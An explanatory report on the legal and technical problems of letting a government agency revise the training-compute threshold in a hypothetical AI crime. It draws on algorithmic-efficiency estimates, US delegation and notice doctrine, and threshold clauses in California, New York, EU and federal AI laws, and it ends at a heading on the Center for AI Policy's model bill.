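# Letting an Agency Revise the Compute Threshold in an AI Crime

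## The question and the legal terms it depends on

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, used to train an AI model, above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. Lawmakers have mostly used such thresholds to decide which developers must file reports or run safety tests. A legislature could also make it a crime, punishable by prison, to train a model above the threshold without permission.

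A compute threshold in a criminal law becomes outdated as developers get more capability out of the same amount of computation. In December 2026 Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the models the AI company Anthropic released that year had used no more than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, took this as bad news for any scheme that polices AI by counting computation. If the legislature wants the crime to keep covering the models it had in mind, somebody has to keep revising the threshold. Legislatures are slow at this, and the obvious candidate is a government agency with technical staff. But then unelected officials would be changing what the crime covers, and the same training run could be lawful in March and punishable by prison in April.

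The legal question is whether a legislature may let an agency revise the compute threshold in an AI crime. In the United States, the closest precedent comes from drug law. Congress lets the Attorney General add substances to the list of controlled drugs, and the Supreme Court upheld a fast-track version of that power in *Touby v. United States* (1991).

### Counting the operations in a training run

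Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers usually count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications on numbers in a format that allows fractions. This total is easy to confuse with speed, because chip makers advertise their products in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. The chip maker's figure would then be the car's top speed.

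To get the total, multiply four things: the top speed of one chip, the number of chips, the fraction of top speed that the chips reach in practice (their utilisation), and the number of seconds the run lasts. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, give realistic values for each. Nvidia's H100 chip peaks near 10^15 operations per second in the usual 16-bit number format. Utilisation in language-model training tends to fall between 20% and 60%, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for an earlier step to finish. The biggest runs usually last two to four months. So take 30,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

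10^15 × 30,000 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 9.3 × 10^25 operations

That is just short of 10^26. At 45% utilisation, the same chips would exceed 10^26, doing about 1.05 × 10^26 operations in the same 90 days. A bigger cluster would reach 10^26 much sooner. The AI company xAI had 100,000 H100s at its Memphis site by July 2024, and a cluster of that size would need 29 days at 40% utilisation.

Developers can also estimate training compute from the model's design. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives a rule of thumb on its methods page, *Estimation*, of six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. By this rule, a model with a trillion parameters reaches 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The rule needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters at a time,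 but developers have the numbers they need before training starts.

Deciding which operations to count is harder than doing the multiplication, and the law journal article found no agreed standard. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and leave out earlier experiments and later fine-tuning. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and even the generation of synthetic data, meaning training text that another model writes. Erben and colleagues would leave out abandoned experiments and synthetic data, though they admit that the Act's wording favors including synthetic data. Two honest developers could thus report different totals for the same model. That is tolerable in a voluntary disclosure, but a criminal statute would have to specify which operations count.

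### An example offence

Suppose Congress made it a crime to knowingly train an AI model with more than 10^26 operations without a licence. This example is convenient to reason with because it is short.

Lawyers break a crime down into elements, and the prosecutor has to prove every one of them beyond a reasonable doubt. The example offence has four:

1. The defendant trained an AI model.
2. The training used more than 10^26 operations.
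3. The defendant had no licence.
4. The defendant acted knowingly.

The first three together make up the actus reus, or prohibited conduct, and the fourth is the state of mind. Courts ordinarily read "knowingly" to require knowledge of the facts, so the prosecutor would have to show that the developer knew the run exceeded 10^26 operations, but would not normally have to show that the developer had read the statute.

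President Biden used the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, to decide which developers had to report to the government. The threshold also appears in a 2025 Senate bill, S. 2938, as part of the definition of an advanced AI system that Congress Docket summarises. The penalty in Congress.wiki's copy of the bill is a fine of at least $1,000,000 a day. Epoch AI estimates that the first model in its dataset to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, and its trend line reaches about 30 such models by the start of 2027. If the threshold stays the same, the example offence is aimed at a small group of very rich companies.

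*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill they are sponsoring, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate the bill's bans or its pause on advanced AI development. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the head of a new AI department would have full authority to define "advanced" and could adjust the threshold as the technology changes. Neither account describes that threshold as an amount of compute, so the bill only loosely matches the example offence. It raises much the same difficulty, however, because an official's definition would help decide who faces prison.

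### How a statute and a regulation make one crime

A statute is a law that the legislature passes. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency issues, using power that a statute gives it. A US agency cannot create a federal crime on its own authority. Congress must make violating the agency's regulation a crime and set the punishment.

The example offence could include a second sentence allowing the agency to replace 10^26 with another number by order. This report calls such an order a threshold order. If the agency issued one lowering the number to 3 × 10^25, the statute would still contain the ban on unlicensed training, the word "knowingly" and the maximum sentence. The order would contain only the new figure. A prosecutor would need both documents, because the charge would come from the statute and the second element from the order. The 90-day run worked out above, at 9.3 × 10^25 operations,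 was legal under the figure Congress wrote but would be about three times the agency's limit.

An agency order that raises the threshold to 10^27 causes less trouble, because it takes conduct out of the crime and a developer who no longer needs a licence has no reason to object. The constitutional dispute is over orders that lower the threshold, which unfortunately are the ones needed as training methods improve.

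*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper on how to write such definitions into law, gives speed and expertise as reasons to involve an agency. Agencies can update a rule more easily than Congress can amend a law, and their staff can study a technical subject in more depth than a congressional office that handles many other issues. Updating a rule can still take several months to several years, because an agency normally has to publish its proposal, take public comments, answer them, publish the final rule and then wait another 30 to 60 days. Congress can shorten this process by statute, and an agency can sometimes skip steps for good cause.

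An agency rule has less democratic legitimacy than an act of Congress, and it can be struck down on some legal grounds that are not available against a statute. The second sentence of the example offence is meant to combine some of the advantages of each. Congress creates the crime and sets the initial threshold, and the agency revises the threshold as needed.

### Delegation, guidance and notice

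That second sentence is a delegation, a provision in a statute that gives another body the power to make binding rules. US agencies generally have only the rulemaking power that Congress delegates to them, so a threshold order issued without a delegation would not bind anyone.

The nondelegation doctrine is the constitutional rule that Congress may not give away its legislative power. The argument for it rests on the separation of powers, and holds that because the Constitution gives Congress the power to legislate, Congress cannot pass that power to the executive branch. A strict reading of the doctrine would invalidate much ordinary regulation, but courts have not adopted one.

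For a delegation to be valid, a US statute must give the agency an intelligible principle to guide it. This test has been easy to meet. *Legal Considerations* reports that the Supreme Court has accepted guidance as loose as an instruction that rules be "generally fair and equitable", and that it has struck down statutes on nondelegation grounds only twice, both times in 1935. Some judges want a tougher test, and Justice Gorsuch sketched one in a 2019 dissent in *Gundy v. United States*.

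Fair notice is the due process requirement that people be able to learn what is criminal before they act. A government can violate it by writing a rule so vague that readers cannot tell what it covers, or by keeping the rule where nobody affected could find it in time. A defendant who could have learned of the rule but never looked usually cannot use lack of notice as a defense.

A developer on trial for the 9.3 × 10^25 run could therefore make two objections. The first is that an agency wrote the rule, when only Congress may decide what is a federal crime and Congress never decided that a run of this size was one. The second is that the developer could not have known the rule, perhaps because the agency changed the number halfway through a three-month run, or because nobody could tell from the order whether synthetic data counted.

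Either complaint can succeed where the other fails. If the agency publicizes its new number widely and gives developers a year to prepare, nobody can claim surprise. But if Congress gave the agency no guidance on how to choose the number, the complaint about authorship is just as strong. If Congress instead writes the whole offence itself and bans the training of any "excessively large" model, the right body has written the law, but developers still do not know how large a model they may train.

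The intelligible-principle and notice requirements both depend on whether legal language is clear enough, but for different readers. An intelligible principle guides the agency and lets a court check whether the agency followed it, so fairly general language about public safety may be enough. Notice is for the people who might go to prison. A general phrase about public safety would be far too vague to define a crime for them, while a figure such as 3 × 10^25 is about as clear as law gets, provided they know what to count. A threshold order is therefore likely to be strong on notice because it gives developers an exact figure, but the delegation is open to challenge because Congress did not choose that figure.

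A narrower challenge to the order is that Congress could have given the agency this power but didn't. If the statute lets the agency change the number and the agency starts regulating by chip type instead, a court can strike down the new rule without deciding a constitutional question.

### Why use a number at all

Congress could avoid having to keep a compute threshold up to date by defining the crime in terms of what the AI can do. Sanders and Casar take this approach when they define superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across many tasks. But *Legal Considerations* observes that capabilities generally can't be measured until training is over, so a developer might learn only afterwards that the run had been a crime. Developers have to budget for compute in advance, and compute is also easier to prove. *The Role of Compute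 Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that cloud companies already bill by chip-hours, from which an outsider can work out the total, whereas there is no standard way to test capabilities and two competent evaluators may reach different answers about the same model. In its guidelines on the AI Act, quoted by PPC Land, the European Commission calls training compute "reasonably straightforward for providers to estimate". The Commission also acknowledges there, as the law firm Slaughter and May reports, that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. Proving that a run used 10^26 operations doesn't prove that the model was dangerous, and a developer with better methods can build a dangerous model with fewer.

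## Why a fixed compute threshold loses its meaning

Developers need fewer operations over time to train a model with a given capability. Researchers keep raising algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields, through better model designs, cleaner training text and better-tuned training runs.

### The erosion formula

Pick a level of capability, and suppose developers need T(0) operations to reach it on the day the statute passes. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g every year, then after t years they need

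T(t) = T(0) / g^t

If g is 3, a capability that initially takes 10^26 operations takes about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years of progress, a 27-fold reduction. If g is 6, it takes about 4.6 × 10^23, a 216-fold reduction. Doubling g makes the reduction eight times as large by the third year because the doubling compounds.

That eightfold gap could decide whether a developer has committed a crime. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations in the third year, and the agency wants the crime to keep covering the same capability. If the agency believes g is 3, it sets the threshold at 3.7 × 10^24, and the run is well below the limit. If it believes g is 6, it sets the threshold at 4.6 × 10^23, and the same run is more than twice the limit. At 40% utilisation, a run of that size needs about 320 H100 chips for 90 days, so the defendant might work for a start-up or a university.

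Three years is also roughly the age of the number, since President Biden's executive order dates from October 2023.

### Estimating the yearly efficiency factor

Nobody can observe g directly, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates it from test scores. A test that is hard enough for a current model can't measure an old model that scores zero on it, so the paper combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. The model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve in the difference between the two, and is 50% when they are equal. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65.

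To separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute, they then compared models that share a training recipe but differ in how much compute was used to train them. They had enough data for three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. On average, ten times the compute raised capability by about 0.39 points. Frontier models were gaining about 0.30 points a year that extra compute could not explain. A year of better methods therefore raised capability about as much as using six times the compute (10^(0.30/0.39) ≈ 6).

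The range around that 6 runs from 1 to 50, which makes it an awkward basis for a prison sentence. Most of the uncertainty comes from the Llama comparison. The Llama 2 models imply a factor of 4 a year and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of 20. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the higher figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. At g = 1 the threshold never erodes, while at g = 50 it falls from 10^26 to 8 × 10^20 in three years.

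Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, has since given a higher estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Ho's best guess is a factor of 10 a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho acknowledges that the guess may be somewhat arbitrary.

Other estimates are lower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets about 3.5 a year by measuring capability as time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks a model can complete. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, lists three similar figures: an older finding that compute requirements halve every eight months (a g of about 2.8), a guess of 4 from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 3 based on the prices of open models.

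*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, gives an estimate at the high end. For each capability level, it identifies the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, then measures how fast this record falls. This may be the more relevant question for a criminal law, since a legislature worried about a dangerous capability wants to know the least compute anyone would need to get it. But few models set such records, so the trend for each level is based on a handful of points, and the analysis combines the trends using subjective weights.

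| Estimate | Yearly factor g | What 10^26 becomes after three years |
|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 (range 1 to 50) | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10 (range 2 to 50) | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| MIRI | 60 | 4.6 × 10^20 |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about 5,000. More data would narrow the gap somewhat, but developers often keep their training compute secret, and some of the disagreement is about how to make the estimates. One of Ho's earlier papers assumed that every lab had equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower, and Ho calls the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

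### Gains that depend on scale

The formula also assumes that g is the same for small and huge training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed innovations from a language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well as before. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two each, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten. An earlier estimate had put the total improvement between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, so the innovations they tested left most of it unexplained.

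Much of it came from a single change. Around 2017 researchers began replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which underlies today's language models. The transformer saved more compute on more ambitious runs. It cut the compute needed by a factor of about 8 at an easy performance target, 29 at a harder one, and, by extrapolation, about 77 at the compute levels of 2017. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a more extreme hypothetical, in which a new method saves a factor of 2 at 10^15 operations and 1,000 at 10^25.

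If this is right, an agency that measured g on the largest models and applied it year after year would cut the threshold too far. As the threshold falls, it corresponds to smaller runs, which benefit less from better methods. Suppose, for illustration, that g is 6 in the first year, 4 in the second and 3 in the third. The equivalent of 10^26 would then be about 1.4 × 10^24, three times as high as if g had stayed at 6. Gundlach and colleagues also show that measured progress can look exponential against one older algorithm and nonexistent against another, so the agency would have to choose a baseline and defend the choice.

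The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, though, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions about runs of 10^23 operations are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Ho converts the results to a g of 2.23 at that scale, and suspects that better training data explains much of what the experiments leave out. Capabilities rose over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with methods that only help at larger scale.

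The value of g can also change over time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In November, AP (2026) reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had unusual access to the company, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. An agency that had to justify a threshold order on a public record could face the same difficulty, because the best evidence about g belongs to the companies it regulates.

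### Frontier models below 10^26

Anthropic replaced some of this guesswork in December 2026, when Kaplan wrote that some Claude models trained with less than 10^26 operations had advanced the frontier. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect Sam McCandlish added that many of the models used considerably less and that outsiders tend to overestimate the figures. backslashN reports that McCandlish also clarified that the count includes post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. A prosecutor therefore could not bring these models over the threshold by adding the compute from those stages.

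The statement covers most of the year's models, so there may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10^26, and that the strongest capabilities may still require runs of about that size.

Under the example offence, Anthropic could have trained most of its 2026 Claude models without a licence and without committing a crime. Kaplan expects this to continue. According to 机器之心's account of his view, a developer that did not limit its own pace of research might stay at the frontier indefinitely without a training run above 10^26. The offence would then apply mainly to developers with worse methods, who need more compute to reach the same capability, and a legislature is very unlikely to want that result.

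California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which impose safety duties on large developers, also use 10^26. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a cut to 10^25. By the formula, a tenfold cut offsets about 2.1 years of progress if g is 3 and 1.3 years if g is 6. Both are shorter than the three years since the executive order, so even 10^25 would already be too high if lawmakers meant to keep the threshold at the 2023 level of capability.

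Kaplan still sees compute as important, because companies need enormous amounts of it for experiments, for generating synthetic data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. But the total compute for one training run, which the example offence counts, has become a poor guide to what the finished model can do.

### Capability from outside the count

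Some of the drift comes from computation that a statute may not count. A developer can train a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. At the same ratio, the student of a teacher trained on 10^26 operations would need only 3 × 10^24. Its developer would need no licence, even if the teacher's developer had held one. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their dataset, so their factor of 6 does not include this effect. If an agency lowered its threshold far enough to catch the best distilled models, it would also catch many ordinary training runs.

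Post-training causes a different problem, because it can make a model more capable without any improvement in pretraining. Three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before post-training begins. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than the reasoning model o3 but a lower score, 137 to 149. Total training compute can also be a poor guide to capability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes a 2025 finding that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

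A statute that counted only pretraining would give developers a reason to move their computation into reinforcement learning. Counting both stages removes that loophole, but an operation in reinforcement learning may add a very different amount of capability from one in pretraining, and the split between the two keeps changing. Switching to another measurement doesn't obviously help. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits tied partly to pretraining loss. Kaplan objects that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, and that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for low loss.

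Computation used after training can also improve a model's results. A user can let the same model reason for longer or run many copies of it on one problem. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. No threshold order can deal with this directly, because the example offence concerns training. An agency could lower the threshold to compensate, but it would have to guess what users will do with the model later.

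### Hooker's criticism

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made many of these points in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). At the time, probably no model had passed 10^26 operations. Hooker argued that the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and that governments were setting thresholds with little evidence. Small new models were already outperforming large older ones, and one of Hooker's examples was Meta's Llama 3 8B, which beat Falcon 180B, a model from the year before that was more than twenty times its size. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train and the Llama model about 7 × 10^23. Hooker also warned that the thresholds ignored gains made after training, and recommended thresholds that change over time, used alongside other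 measures of risk.

Defenders of thresholds accepted much of this. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* (2024), agreed that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and that regulators should update the thresholds. They defended thresholds as an initial filter that picks out models for a closer look. Evaluations then determine what the developer has to do, so catching a harmless model leads only to some unnecessary paperwork.

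That defence is weaker for a crime. A defendant can't answer the charge in the example offence by proving that the model was harmless. The licence helps a little, since a developer who applies for one gets the closer look that Heim and Koessler had in mind. But someone who misjudges whether they need a licence could be prosecuted, instead of just being late with a filing.

Events since 2024 have mostly supported Hooker's view that any fixed number is unstable. The Claude disclosure is the clearest case, and the reasoning models show how much capability can come from other sources. There is less support for the stronger claim that compute is a poor indicator of capability. Within each Llama family, capability rose steadily with compute, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, the best methods bring larger gains to developers who have a lot of it. At a given moment, compute still distinguishes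 more capable models from less capable ones reasonably well, at least among developers with similar methods.

### Why an agency might need to raise the number

Every argument so far has been for lowering the threshold, but cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 69 million hours of H100 time, which would cost roughly $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. If the price of computation halves every two years, the same run will cost a little over $4 million after ten years. A crime that Congress aimed at a few very rich companies would by then cover hospitals, universities and mid-sized software firms, most of them doing nothing unusual for their time.

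Whether the agency should let those developers go depends on the purpose of the crime. If Congress wants to stop anyone from building a model with a particular dangerous capability, falling prices are more concerning because more people can afford the run, and the threshold should fall according to the erosion formula. If Congress wants to license only the most advanced developers of the day, the threshold should rise with the size of their runs. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. A threshold that started at 10^26 and grew at that rate would reach about 6.9 × 10^27 after three years, nearly 1,900 times as high as one that tracked a fixed capability at g = 3. The Claude figures suggest that not all frontier runs have grown that fast, which would make the gap smaller but not eliminate it.

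A fixed capability can also become less dangerous. Banks and hospitals may patch the software flaws that a model of a certain strength could exploit, or so many people may already have such a model that licensing the next one achieves nothing. An agency might then have good reason to raise the threshold even as algorithms become more efficient. An agency instructed only to keep the number "up to date" would not know whether to raise or lower it.

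## How AI laws and bills provide for changing the number

Lawmakers in California, New York, Brussels and Washington have had to decide what happens when the compute threshold in an AI law goes out of date. Nearly all of their clauses on this belong to laws that rely on civil penalties, which are sums the government recovers from a violator, usually by proving that a violation more likely than not took place. A civil penalty can reach millions of dollars a day, but it does not carry prison time or a criminal record.

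| Law or bill | Who may change the number | Direction and standard | Procedure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | Commerce Department | Either way, "as needed" | Regular updates | None in the order, which required reports |
| California SB 1047, May 2024 text | Nobody | Down, to match 2024 performance | Developer estimates | Civil |
| California SB 1047, final text (vetoed) | State agency, from 2027 | Either way, above a fixed cost floor | Regulation | Civil |
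| EU AI Act | European Commission | Either way, to follow technical progress | Delegated act | Administrative fine |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Legislature | Legislature's choice | Yearly advice from a state department | Civil |
| New York RAISE Act (effective January 2027) | Legislature | Legislature's choice | Yearly advice from a state office | Civil |
| Great American AI Act (2026 draft) | Congress | Congress's choice | Advice from a federal AI center | Fines of up to $1 million a day |
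| FRONTIER Act (2026 bill) | Commerce Department official | Up only, to match catastrophic risk | Notice and comment, 180-day delay | Civil; criminal for willfully defying an emergency order |
| Center for AI Policy model bill (2024) | Head of a new agency | To keep protecting against major security risks | Notice and comment, yearly review | Civil and criminal |

### Agency powers and a self-adjusting definition

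President Biden's executive order had the loosest clause. It told the Commerce Department to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions that would trigger its reporting duties. As *Legal Considerations* explains, 10^26 was a placeholder until the department wrote its own definition, with a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Commerce could have replaced compute with another measure. The order's main guidance was a broad description of dangerous models, such as those that help non-experts make weapons or that evade human control. That much discretion is easier to accept when a company only has to file a report. Because the clause was not in a statute, President Trump could end it without Congress.

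California's SB 1047 took two quite different approaches in successive versions. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, plus any model trained with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 10^26 model from 2024. That version in effect used the erosion formula without specifying g. A developer planning a run of 10^24 operations for 2027 would be covered if g is 6 but not if g is 3.

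Because no agency would issue a new number, nobody could complain that an agency had written the law. The clause would also have covered developers with unusually good methods, whom the example offence does not cover. But the developer would have to predict, before training a model, how well it would perform. In a civil case, a court can decide afterwards whether the prediction was reasonable and adjust the penalty. In a criminal case, a jury would have to decide whether the run exceeded an unwritten limit.

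The final version dropped the performance test. Until 2027, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would set the compute threshold, and the original definition would stay in force until the agency acted. That default is sensible because a slow agency would not leave the law without a compute threshold. But only the legislature could change the $100 million floor, and a model had to exceed both thresholds to be covered.

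The $100 million floor would have taken away much of the agency's power. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip and 40% utilisation, that sum buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations. The agency could have lowered its figure to 10^25, but at those prices the law still would not have covered a developer until its training run passed 7.2 × 10^25. If the price of computation then halved every two years, the floor would correspond to about 2.9 × 10^26 operations after four years, and the agency could not have kept the threshold at 10^26. *Legal Considerations* describes the change as a switch from guarding against a definition that is too narrow to guarding against one that is too broad.

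Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. He wrote in his veto message that any effective framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quoted the message in a 2025 analysis.

The European Union gives its executive more discretion. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which brings extra duties. The European Commission may amend the figure and add benchmarks to reflect developments such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Those two developments can justify opposite changes to the figure, and the Commission decides how to weigh them. It makes changes through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that the European Parliament or the Council can block by objecting within a few months.

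The number matters less in Europe than in the example offence. A developer above 10^25 can argue that its model does not pose the risks the Act is concerned with, and the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 on other grounds. The Commission can therefore correct for a misplaced threshold model by model. The penalty for developers of these models is a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

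### Recommendations to the legislature

SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025 after the veto, fixes the threshold at 10^26 in the statute instead of letting the agency change it. Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) calls SB 53 the first American legislation to use a compute threshold. The California Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year and recommends updates to the legislature, but it cannot make them itself.

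California's SB 53 counts the compute used in the first training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or material modification, according to Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53 Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers*. A developer that keeps improving a model could therefore cross the 10^26 threshold months after the original run ended. Penalties are civil. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025), the state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation for failures such as not publishing a required document or making false statements about risk.

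New York has nearly the same arrangement. Governor Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets the threshold at 10^26 and creates an office within the state's financial regulator. From January 2028, the office must publish a yearly report that includes any "recommended updates to this article".

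The office can also make rules to implement the Act, but it probably can't use them to change the number. The Act gives the office no express power over the definition, and *Legal Considerations* notes that a regulation generally can't override a definition in a statute. So the legislature might first receive official advice about the number more than four years after Biden's order introduced it. At a g of 3, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 10^24 by then.

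One part of the RAISE Act comes fairly close to the example offence. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a model above the threshold in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement is much weaker than a licence, since the developer mainly has to name its owners and contacts and pay a share of the office's costs, and the Act does not expressly let the office refuse a filing. After notice and a hearing, the office can impose a civil penalty of $1,000 for each day without a current statement. The larger civil penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, apply to failures such as not reporting a serious incident.

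The Great American AI Act, a federal draft from June 2026, would copy the advisory approach. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft's definition of a frontier model largely follows the state laws, including the 10^26 figure. According to a Cato Institute analysis, a federal center for AI standards would suggest updates to that definition. The provisions on the center would expire after three years, so Congress would have to renew them to keep getting the advice.

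An advisory clause avoids the complaint that an agency has written the law, because only the legislature changes the number. It does not solve the problem of speed. Expert advice may make an amendment easier to draft, but the legislature still has to find time to pass it.

### The FRONTIER Act's one-way power

Of the federal proposals, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most carefully written clause for updating the threshold. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The threshold starts at 10^26, again counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the number but not lower it, by regulation after public notice and comment.

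In using this power, the Under Secretary must choose the level that best covers the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and excludes others. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The Under Secretary must also take into account algorithmic and hardware efficiency, the cost of training, inflation and the effect on regulated companies.

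These instructions don't fit a power only to raise the threshold. Suppose that by 2029 developers can build a catastrophically risky model with 10^25 operations. Under the criteria, the threshold should then be below 10^25, but the Under Secretary would have no power to set it there. The bill requires a review at least every two years, but only of whether an increase is warranted. An official could conclude that 10^26 was far too high and publish the reasons on the department's website, but couldn't lower the number.

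The sponsors presumably wanted to assure smaller developers that the agency could never extend the law to them. A power that only narrows the law is also much easier to defend in court. But it doesn't let the agency lower the threshold, which becomes necessary as algorithms improve and developers need less compute to reach the same capabilities.

The clause protects developers well against surprise. A new number takes effect no sooner than 180 days after final publication and applies only to obligations that arise afterwards. Since the biggest training runs usually last two to four months, most runs under way at publication would finish before the number changed. These protections would matter more in a law that let the agency lower the threshold, because a lower threshold could unexpectedly bring a developer under the law.

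The updating clause also has a drafting slip. It refers to the compute threshold in "subsection (l) of section 2", but the bill numbers its definitions, and the one for a frontier model is paragraph (12). A court would probably work out the meaning, since l is the twelfth letter of the alphabet, but a defence lawyer in a criminal case would raise the mistake.

Most of the bill's penalties are civil, at up to $1 million per violation per day, but willfully violating an emergency order would be a crime. The Secretary of Commerce could issue such an order to suspend or restrict the development or use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary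 would have to justify the order. Violating an order would also carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

That crime consists of defying an order that the government would have served on the developer by name, so training a model with more than 10^26 operations would not be enough to commit it. The compute threshold still limits the crime, because the Secretary can issue these orders only for frontier models, which by definition took more than 10^26 operations. The emergency power would not cover a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, however dangerous it turned out to be. Nor would it cover most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, since Kaplan disclosed that they took no more than 10^26 operations. A revision could only narrow the crime, because orders could cover even fewer models if the Under Secretary raised the number.

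The bill had made little progress in Congress by early autumn. In August, Kelley (2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a committee to take it up in September. On September 17, Saxena (2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*) reported that none of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor.

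### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

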